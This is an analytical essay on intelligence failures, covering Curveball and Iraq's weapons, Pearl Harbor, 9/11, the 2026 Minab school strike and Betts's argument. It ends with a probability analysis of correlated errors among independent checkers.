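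By October 2002 the agencies had moved from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it "has" them. The estimate attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three, associated with an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, was already a known fabricator. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice about him in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

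The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they were vouching for him. Readers generally assume that somebody has checked a finished intelligence report in standard format, and this one gave them little reason to suspect otherwise.

### Where the doubts stopped

Around the time the estimate went to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. According to the division head, the representative replied that Curveball was crazy, that seeing him would be "a waste of time" and that he might be a fabricator. The BND would deny all this officially. The division head says he passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other good sources on the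 mobile plants.

In December an aide to the CIA's deputy director called a meeting to settle the matter. One of the division chief's subordinates, an operations officer, argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, whose reporting had improved over time, then declined after he received the right to stay in Germany. A WINPAC analyst answered that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The officer replied that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had visited the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The aide trusted the analyst as the "master of" the case and played down the doubts in his written summary.

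The operations officer says she then took her objections to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her that analysts should decide. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but told the commission that he would have agreed that it was their decision. People who had only read Curveball's reports therefore made the final decision on whether he was lying.

Separating collection from judgment normally protects analysts from a case officer who has grown too fond of his source. In this case, the analysts were attached to the source and the operations officers had doubts about him. The separation did produce an independent challenge, but nobody outside WINPAC had clear authority to suspend the use of his reports until someone had answered the challenge.

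Secretary of State Colin Powell had several days to remove doubtful intelligence before he made the public case against Iraq at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reports. The division chief says he cut Curveball's material from a draft of the speech and warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin. He also says that the night before the speech he told the CIA's director, George Tenet, by phone that the German reporting had problems. McLaughlin does not remember the division chief's warning, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball in that call.

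The commission could not establish who was right. But it found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials wrote it down or passed it up the chain of command, and no evidence that any of the criticism reached Powell. Powell used Curveball's claims in the speech, along with the report from the known fabricator. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended the preparatory meetings but had not realised that the passage came from the same man.

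After the invasion, CIA analysts learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office had begun the secret programme. He had also been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have seen the accident that killed 12 workers. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency recalled his reports two months later. One analyst who had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was lying said his office director accused him of "making waves" and that his superiors later asked him to leave WINPAC.

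### The aluminium tubes and the dissents

The agencies argued much more openly about the nuclear programme. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. The CIA and the DIA thought these were rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for artillery rockets.

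It had strong evidence. Iraq already used tubes of exactly the same dimensions and alloy in its Nasser 81 rocket, and had told international inspectors so in 1996. The tubes would also have made very inefficient rotors. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with these rotors to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more centrifuges than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated.

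The CIA drew confidence from the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story".

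Three agencies recorded formal dissents in the estimate:

| Agency | What it disputed | How its position compares with the postwar findings |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The revival of the nuclear programme, and the use of the tubes in centrifuges | Closest to the truth on the nuclear programme, and right about the tubes |
| Energy Department | The use of the tubes in centrifuges | Right about the tubes, but wrong to agree that Iraq was reviving the programme |
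| Air Force | The claim that the new drones were mainly for chemical or biological attack | Right: Iraq was developing them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

Even the State Department, which dissented, allowed that the evidence might indicate a limited effort to rebuild Iraq's nuclear programme. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding it, because of other purchases, the reassignment of nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq wanted uranium from Africa. One of the department's analysts denied that politicians had pressed it to agree, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme.

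None of these dissents challenged the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department knew enough about centrifuges, and the Air Force enough about aircraft, to dispute what the CIA inferred from particular objects. No agency had comparable evidence of its own about the supposed mobile plants.

The wording of the estimate also made it hard to see how much weight each agency's opinion deserved. The intercept and imagery agencies agreed with the CIA about the tubes, and the estimate reported this as the view of "most agencies". One senior official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department. The estimate counted both the CIA and the Energy Department as supporting its main nuclear judgment, even though the CIA would not have reached that judgment without the tubes and the Energy Department rejected them as evidence.

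### How one source came to look like several

Circular reporting occurs when one report arrives by several routes and people count it as several confirmations. The BND shared Curveball's information with the Americans and other services. At a meeting in 2001, all the participating services judged the core of his reporting reliable. The aide's summary in December 2002 then listed the judgment of several foreign services among the reasons to trust him. These services had mostly assessed the same man's account, so their agreement gave the CIA little new evidence that it was true.

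The commission thought Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq partly because they shared reports without identifying the sources. Analysts in Washington faced a similar problem, since they usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one person or several. The president's daily briefings also returned repeatedly to the same subjects, so one source's claims could look like a growing body of evidence.

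Curveball's reports about biological weapons also affected the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports pushed them back towards their earlier view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The chemical judgment therefore rested partly on the biological one, though the two looked like separate evidence about Iraq's intentions.

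Satellite images also gave analysts false confirmation. The images seemed to show more movement at ammunition depots, so analysts concluded that Iraq had recently added to its chemical stocks. But the United States had more than doubled its imagery collection against suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how large the increase was. Some of the apparent rise in activity may have come from taking more photographs. Imagery analysts later decided that the movements were probably routine maintenance and supply work.

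Nobody at the CIA did a simple check on an important set of documents. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service reported that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. An Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal in October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be forgeries. The CIA took months to examine them. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, its staff immediately saw that they were fake. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

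### The assumption the agencies shared

Before the Gulf War of 1991, American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Inspectors then discovered that its programme was much more advanced. Iraq also concealed its biological programme for several years and repeatedly obstructed inspections. Given this history, it was sensible to suspect in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons again. The commission called this starting hypothesis "not unreasonable", but found that analysts came to presume it was true.

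Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. WINPAC's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them. In 12 years, the agencies produced no paper examining whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his stocks to escape sanctions. The intelligence officer responsible for the region said that this idea would have been very difficult to publish, even as a deliberate exercise in challenging the consensus.

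The assumption also affected collection. After 1998 the CIA had no source of its own inside Iraq dedicated to reporting on these weapons programmes. Several human sources nevertheless said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. Collectors tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation and were often instructed to seek information that would support the prevailing view. The belief about Iraq affected both collection and analysis across several organisations, as Aman's belief about Egypt had within one in 1973.

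The commission found no case in which political pressure made an analyst change a judgment, though many people suspected that it was the real cause of the mistake. The commission's finding depends heavily on analysts' own accounts, and people do not always notice why a conclusion feels safe. The commission did find a climate in which war seemed inevitable and some managers rewarded agreement. Pressure from managers to agree was not unique to the Iraq analysts. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent in surveys of all CIA analysts.

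The commission had no mandate to investigate how politicians used the intelligence or whether they exaggerated it. Some officials did not rely on the agencies alone, and a policy office in the Pentagon wrote rival assessments of Iraq's links to terrorism.

*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate committee found the estimate's main judgments either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The estimate included some caveats, but they were easy to miss. The admission that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War appeared on page 13, after the estimate had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it. Later American standards required analysts to describe their sources and uncertainties more clearly.

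### Britain's separate collectors and assessors

Britain separates its main collectors of foreign intelligence from the people who draft national assessments, yet its assessments of Iraq were also badly wrong. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed them in July 2004. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) examines the review's findings about MI6's sources and the officers who checked them.

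Four main sources supplied MI6's reporting from Iraq, and two of them produced about two-thirds of the reports it circulated on the country. The first was reliable about matters he knew directly, but he was repeating what others had told him about chemical and biological weapons. The second passed on claims from a contact with links to opposition groups, and MI6 later seriously doubted that contact. The other two remained reliable after the war and had given a less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons.

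MI6 had included a warning about the second source's contact in its reports, but the assessors and the government still relied too heavily on some of the human reporting. Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Butler had found reason to question the reporting behind the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. Butler had also found that a foreign service's reports about biological agents were "seriously flawed". Those reports contained Curveball's claims, which had reached London too.

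MI6's Requirements staff told the operational side what customers wanted and checked whether its reports were reliable before MI6 sent them out. For much of the service's history they were independent of the officers who ran agents, and their director sat on MI6's board alongside the director of operations. In 1979 MI6 put Requirements and operations under one director. After the Cold War it cut its staff by a quarter. It also placed the Requirements sections under the regional managers who ran operations, so the people checking a report now answered to managers with a stake in its success.

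Davies sees this as a much longer decline than Butler described. One former officer told him that case officers tend to become loyal to their agents, which makes "sheep out of goats", and that the Requirements sections were there to stop this. The same officer also saw an advantage in bringing case officers and checkers together, since checkers who knew more about an agent could spot a fabrication sooner. Butler concluded that urgent demands for intelligence on Iraq, combined with earlier cuts, had left the Requirements staff unable to evaluate the reports rigorously. The Requirements staff lacked independence, and there were also too few of them for the work.

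Secrecy also kept some experts from checking the evidence. In September 2002 MI6 circulated a report from a "new source on trial" that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. The report reassured officials who were drafting the government's public dossier on Iraq. MI6 did not show it to Brian Jones, an expert in the defence ministry's intelligence staff, or to his team, although some of Jones's superiors saw it and thought it justified the dossier's certainty. Butler's committee concluded that MI6 was wrong to keep the report from these experts. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, after the chain of sources behind it had been discredited.

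Butler also examined British intelligence on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Davies describes these as four successes beside one failure, Iraq. The successes give reason to doubt that the British system was generally broken, though they may have depended less on second-hand reports about a closed regime. On Iraq, Butler found some groupthink and a tendency to overcompensate for having underestimated the country before 1991, which closely resembles what happened in Washington.

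### Would more independent agencies have got Iraq right?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, reviewed the official inquiries into Iraq and thought they relied too much on hindsight. He agreed that analysts had been too certain and had not tested alternatives properly. But he argued that the evidence available in 2002 made it reasonable to infer that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The best explanation seemed to be that Iraq had something to hide, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and accepted years of sanctions when full cooperation with inspectors might have ended them.

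The postwar evidence gives his argument considerable support. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had wanted sanctions lifted but did not want Iran to know that he had no weapons. His own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that he had none. Even the commission, which blamed analysts for never considering this possibility, thought that doing so would probably not have led them to the right answer.

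Jervis's defence is less convincing for the evidence that made the agencies so confident. The purpose of the tubes was largely a technical question, and the Energy Department had published the measurements that pointed to rockets. The CIA had a file of warnings about Curveball before the war. A general suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons did not justify saying it definitely had biological ones, or presenting one unvetted man's story as if it came from several sources.

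The agencies had different chiefs and staff, but they relied largely on the same source about biological weapons and began with the same assumption about almost everything. Their mistake was a correlated failure, in which several checkers are wrong on the same case more often than they would be by chance. The agencies needed separate evidence, and people with enough independence and authority to challenge the shared assumption.

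Even with such separation, most analysts might still have believed that Iraq had some banned weapons. But they could have told Congress that they were inferring this from Iraq's past behaviour, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that the story of the mobile plants came mainly from a man American intelligence had not been able to vet.

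## When does separation cause the failure?

Before the Iraq war, analysts outside the CIA trusted Curveball partly because nobody had shown them the messages about his behaviour. Critics of separation argue that it normally keeps information from people in this way. Evidence of a threat usually reaches a government in fragments that mean little on their own. If each fragment stays with whoever collected it, nobody may have enough of them to recognise that an attack is being prepared. Dividing the work also lets people assume that someone else has checked a fact or passed on a warning. A single service can lose track of its own files too, as Aman did with Hamas's plan, but its chief can at least order everyone working on a subject to read them.

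### Pearl Harbor

When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, killing about 2,400 Americans, the United States was reading Japan's main diplomatic code. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter traced what happened to the decoded messages, known as Magic, and to the other signs of an attack. She concluded that the government had plenty of evidence, but that no person or agency ever had all of it at one moment.

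Much of this came from fear that Japan would change the code if it learned that Americans were reading it. Only a small group of senior officials in Washington therefore saw Magic. Officers carried the messages around in locked pouches, waited while each official read them, and took them back, which made it hard to compare one day's messages with the previous month's. The commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, did not receive them regularly.

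In late September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The US Army had translated the request by 9 October, but nobody sent it to Kimmel or Short. Wohlstetter pointed out that Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and that officers in Washington could reasonably read what now looks like an obvious clue as Japanese thoroughness.

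Rivalry and false assumptions did further damage. The navy's war planners had taken over the job of judging what an enemy would do, which left naval intelligence to collect and distribute information. The planners' chief, Richmond Kelly Turner, wrongly believed that Kimmel was already getting Magic. In Hawaii, Short responded to a late November war warning by guarding against sabotage and parking his aircraft close together. Navy officers thought the army was on full alert, while army officers thought the navy was flying long-range patrols.

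Wohlstetter did not think pooling the evidence would have guaranteed a warning. The true signals were mixed in with many irrelevant and contradictory ones, which she called noise, and most officials expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia. But someone who had the harbour message, the intercepts about the failing negotiations and Short's reply to the war warning would have had good reason to ask about Hawaii. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the agency the job of combining what the separate departments knew.

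### September 2001

Sixty years after Pearl Harbor, the CIA was one of the agencies holding information back. In January 2000 it followed suspected members of al-Qaeda to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa, and later that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on the State Department's watchlist until August 2001. On 11 September, both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

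The FBI also kept information from its own staff. Rules known as "the wall" limited contact between its intelligence and criminal investigators, so that prosecutors could not use intelligence surveillance to avoid the stricter requirements for a criminal warrant. Officials often applied the rules more strictly than the law required. In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York asked to join the search for Mihdhar. Headquarters refused because he was a criminal investigator, and he replied that someday somebody would die.

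*Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017), a review by a former CIA officer, picks out three root causes from the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report: too little money, too little urgency about terrorism across the government, and barriers to communication between and within agencies. The commission thought that putting the two men on the watchlist probably wouldn't have prevented the attacks by itself. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time of the attacks, believed al-Qaeda would have replaced them and attacked later.

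It is also misleading to blame the missed names on the division between collectors and analysts, because the CIA's Counterterrorism Center had put case officers and analysts together since 1986. The center had FBI staff on loan as well. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that one of them drafted a message telling the bureau about Mihdhar's visa, but that the center never sent it, so the information did not reach the agency that could have looked for the men inside the United States.

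### Remedies that joined the roles

The 9/11 Commission wanted a National Counterterrorism Center to unite intelligence and operational planning across what it called the "foreign-domestic divide", and the government set one up in 2004. Its analysts come from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies and can search many of those agencies' databases from one place. They write joint assessments and maintain the central list of known and suspected terrorists. The center plans operations but does not direct them. It has no spies or listening stations of its own, so it pools evidence for judgment without taking over collection.

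Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on the reforms, thought the commission's account did not support its proposed remedy. As Petersen summarises him, the account described poor management, and the sensible response to that is to change the managers. Posner also complained that the commissioners had spread the blame evenly because they wanted to be unanimous.

The new center had a serious failure on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him that November. Other intelligence indicated that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing an attack and working with a Nigerian. The White House review found that, unlike in 2001, analysts at the center and the CIA had access to the relevant intelligence. Nobody connected it, and no single office had clear responsibility for following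 up the leads.

John Brennan, the presidential adviser who led that review, later became director of the CIA and took integration further. In March 2015 he announced ten mission centers, each covering a region or a problem such as weapons proliferation, where analysts would work beside case officers under one head. The old directorates would still recruit and train both groups. He modeled the centers on the Counterterrorism Center. In such a center, an analyst can tell a case officer what to ask a source.

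Some CIA veterans objected. Melvin Goodman, a former analyst who had accused the agency in 1991 of slanting its work on the Soviet Union, argued that analysts would lose the distance they need from operations. The head of the clandestine service, who reportedly opposed the plan, retired shortly before Brennan announced it. Critics also feared that urgent operational questions would crowd out long-term research. The Counterterrorism Center gave them some reason to worry. According to The Washington Post, by 2011 about a fifth of the CIA's analysts were "targeters", who find people for the agency to recruit, arrest or kill. There is no public evidence that a mission center has slanted an assessment to protect its own operation, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if one had.

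### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Most of what is publicly known comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and video.

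Sources disagree about how many people died. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, and Iranian officials at first said at least 175 people had died. In July, an Associated Press investigation carried by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), found no complete list of the dead.

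The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, describes a 2013 satellite image that shows the building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A satellite image from December 2025, two months before the strike, shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

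None of this changed the building's entry in the target database, which the DIA maintains. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with targeting told The Washington Post that the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war, was probably responsible for this one, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Central Command's officers then used the DIA's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike.

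An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but used a digital tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. At least two other intelligence databases also had no connection to the official one. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing information in, and its automated replacement is years late.

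This was a failure of communication within a single military. The analyst did the work correctly, but the people choosing targets received only the old label. Officials had made a similar mistake in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times (2026) reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

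Later reporting makes the Minab strike look less like a software accident. Three sources told CNN that the military's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to check old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commanders would have learned from these warnings that the entry was old, but the analyst's note, which would have shown them that the site had changed, would have been much harder to ignore. Vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target, is optional under military doctrine, and it remains unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school.

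A United Nations fact-finding mission took a harsher view in September. Crust News reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

Whether AI played a part is still in dispute. The military was using Maven, a targeting system that incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude. In March, officials told The New York Times that they thought the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the bombing. The base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over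 decades. He argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

The evidence on the other side has grown since then. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during the planning. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished findings include overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery. That account is second-hand, and Crust News, which relays it, is openly hostile to the administration. O'Connor also cites several media reports of overreliance.

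The two accounts are compatible. People probably mislabelled the building, and the software may then have passed the label on with a precision and speed that discouraged checking. But nobody has published what the overreliance consisted of. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does.

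### Does every remedy create a new failure?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that organisational reform cannot eliminate intelligence failures, because most reforms that cure one fault introduce or worsen another, no procedure can remove the ambiguity of the evidence, and better analysis cannot make up for leaders who have too little time or have already decided what they believe.

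Betts set out the drawbacks of the usual proposals. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many false alarms that people stop listening, and the precautions may provoke the enemy. A leader who hears several agencies argue their cases may end up more confused, or choose the view he already liked. Merging the agencies reduces the confusion by hiding the disagreement. Betts still thought modest improvements were worth making, but he advised governments to plan for surprise and to develop some "tolerance for disaster".

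The history since then supports much of this. Americans responded to Pearl Harbor and the 2001 attacks by bringing information together, while Israel's Agranat Commission responded to the surprise attack of 1973 by recommending more separate assessors. Each remedy suited the failure that had just happened. The National Counterterrorism Center gave analysts access to the evidence about Abdulmutallab, but it was mixed with a vast amount of other material, and it was unclear who was responsible for acting on it. Betts later observed that analysts drew too few connections between pieces of evidence before September 2001 and too many in the case of Iraq.

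Minab fits Betts's argument less well. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have cost money and produced some additional alerts, but it is hard to see what new danger it would have created. A link would not have stopped a hurried commander from bypassing the warning, but it would have shown him the right fact. Some failures come from a conflict between two good aims, such as protecting a source and informing a commander, but others come from old equipment that nobody has replaced, and Betts's argument does not excuse those.

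His most lasting claim is that the leaders who use intelligence make the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collect or analyse it. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* applies the same idea to the decision to attack Iran.

### When leaders ignore or punish the assessor

In 2025, the United States had all the separate bodies that reformers usually ask for, and some of their staff lost their jobs after reaching conclusions that contradicted the president. That spring, the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. President Donald Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting people without the usual hearings. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation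 of intelligence.

A month later American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had "obliterated" them. A preliminary DIA assessment, made with low confidence, put the delay to Iran's programme at months, not years. It leaked, and the White House called it flat-out wrong. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said newer intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. That August the DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, lost his post. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the contradiction mattered more than the leak.

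In the same month, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. According to The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet*, written by one of the 37, she accused them of politicising intelligence, failing to protect information and breaking professional standards. That official denies posting political commentary and learned of the decision from a friend who saw it on social media. Burgess, in *Clearance as Retribution*, calls the revocations political revenge and notes that many of the officials had worked on foreign interference in American elections. Julia Curlee, a CIA analyst dismissed in 2025, told PBS that the government was driving out experts for who they were or what they said.

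Both sides therefore say they are defending intelligence against politics. Most of the critics lost jobs or clearances, and Gabbard's published accusations were too general for an outsider to test. Nobody has shown how many assessments changed as a result. But analysts can become cautious without proof of a policy. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that the dismissals are teaching her former colleagues to keep quiet.

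The intelligence agencies apparently did speak up before the Iran war. Just Security recounts that they warned about Iran's ability to retaliate and about the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Israel's prime minister told Trump that a quick attack might bring down the regime, an idea Ratcliffe reportedly called "farcical". The CIA judged that hardliners might replace Iran's supreme leader if he died. Trump ordered the attack anyway. Nine months later, the leader's son was in charge and Iran was still attacking the few tankers that entered the strait.

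The administration denies that it overlooked the danger. Asked about the strait, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We planned for it. We recognize it." A president may also hear a warning, weigh it and accept the risk, which is his job and not an intelligence failure. Just Security finds this defence weak because most of the president's senior security officials had rejected the hope of regime change outright. Moving analysts to another agency would have made little difference, since the head of the CIA had already given the unwelcome answer.

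Punishing an assessor can also stop leaders from ordering the next assessment. After a notable strike, the DIA normally reviews all the intelligence to establish what happened and why it matters. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. His sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat of the previous year's trouble over the nuclear sites. But a US official told him that an independent investigation had replaced the review because the strike needed a thorough inquiry by someone outside the agencies involved.

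That is a fair argument for separation, but Central Command then restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the interviews to avoid the same mistake.

### Sharing evidence and sharing conclusions

Turner, the CIA's Counterterrorism Center and the Minab analyst's software all kept evidence from people who needed it. Agencies usually share conclusions more readily than evidence, because a conclusion is short and doesn't reveal its source. But the person who receives it cannot see how old it is or what it is based on. Western services shared claims about Iraq's weapons without identifying the sources, so several services repeating one man's story could look like independent confirmation. The target database gave Central Command the label "military" without the observation that showed the label was out of date.

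Agencies can share evidence without agreeing on what it means. Assessors at different agencies could read the same original reports, with their dates and enough information about the sources to judge them, and each write down a conclusion before seeing anyone else's. The Energy Department did something close to this with Iraq's aluminium tubes. It had the same measurements as the CIA and was free to disagree about what they meant.

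Sharing intelligence more widely increases the risk of leaks. The 9/11 Commission believed that al-Qaeda's leaders had stopped using one means of communication after a newspaper revealed that Americans were listening to it. Assessors who all read the same false report may also all believe it. Showing Curveball's full file to every agency would have helped mainly because some officers had recorded their doubts in it.

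## How does one error pass through every stage?

Suppose the crates in the earlier ship example really hold milking machines. The dock worker has never been near them, but he hopes to be paid, so he has told his case officer that they hold centrifuge parts. Three groups could stop his story before it reaches a minister. The collecting agency checks its source, the analysts compare his account with other evidence, and the assessors question the draft. Suppose also that each group, working alone, would let through 10 percent of such false stories.

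If each of the three groups accepts 10 percent of false stories and they make their mistakes independently, all three will accept a given false story with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If they always fail on the same stories, the probability is 10 percent, and the second and third checks add nothing. Now suppose that 5 percent of false stories come with something that fools all three groups, such as a forged shipping document. Each group must then miss about 5.3 percent of the other stories to reach its overall rate of 10 percent. If those misses are independent, all three groups will miss the same story only about 0.015 percent of the time. The joint miss rate is therefore about 5 percent, some fifty times what it would be if all mistakes were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the forgeries.

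A fourth check with the same weakness would leave the joint miss rate at 5 percent until somebody spotted the forgeries. If the errors were independent, it would cut the rate to 0.01 percent.

An error can get past every stage in four main ways: the stages share a source, they share an assumption, an early assessment determines what evidence arrives later, or doubts disappear as people rewrite the report.

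### One source, many readers

The classic argument for asking more people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. The theorem applies when a group answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the members' errors are independent. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For example, if each assessor is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of a panel of nine is right 90 percent of the time.

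Adding two members to a panel can change the result only if the majority rests on a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. In such a close case, the other votes cancel out and one existing member decides. If each member is independently right 70 percent of the time, the probability that this member is wrong and both newcomers are right is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7 percent. The probability of the reverse is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.3 percent. The newcomers therefore correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. If members are right less than half the time, then by the same arithmetic, larger panels are less accurate.

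The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistakes because they heard the same witness, so their votes are not independent. Dietrich and List (2004) applied this to Condorcet's result in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, where the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit as well, because the votes suggest that the evidence is misleading.

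In the ship case, suppose that reports like the dock worker's are accurate 80 percent of the time, and that each assessor interprets a report correctly 70 percent of the time. One assessor will be right in 62 percent of cases, either by reading an accurate report correctly or by misreading a false one. Nine assessors voting on the same report will be right in 74 percent. No panel, however large, can exceed 80 percent, because voting corrects mistakes in reading the report but not mistakes in the report itself. Here the report is false, so a panel of nine would reach the wrong verdict 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single assessor. The foreign services that vouched for Curveball were much like this panel.

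Unlike a jury, assessors can ask for more evidence. A customs inspection of the crates would help more than any number of extra readers, provided the inspector did not also rely on the dock worker.

### The same assumption

People with separate evidence can still make the same mistake. Suppose one analyst studies the telephone call about the ship, another the buyer's bank records and a third the cargo list, and each finds that the buyer is hiding behind a front company. Suppose also that nine in ten weapons buyers in that country use front companies, as do eight in ten ordinary importers. An analyst who began with even odds that the buyer wanted weapons should then raise them only to nine to eight, or 53 percent. But all three analysts assume that only weapons buyers use front companies, so each becomes nearly certain, and their agreement looks like confirmation from three sources.

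The Senate Intelligence Committee found this reasoning in the American work on Iraq. Analysts argued that Iraq would have no reason to hide lawful purchases, but it routinely used front companies to buy legitimate goods. The official route under United Nations sanctions was slow, and the UN often refused goods that might also have a military use. Secret deals also made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience.

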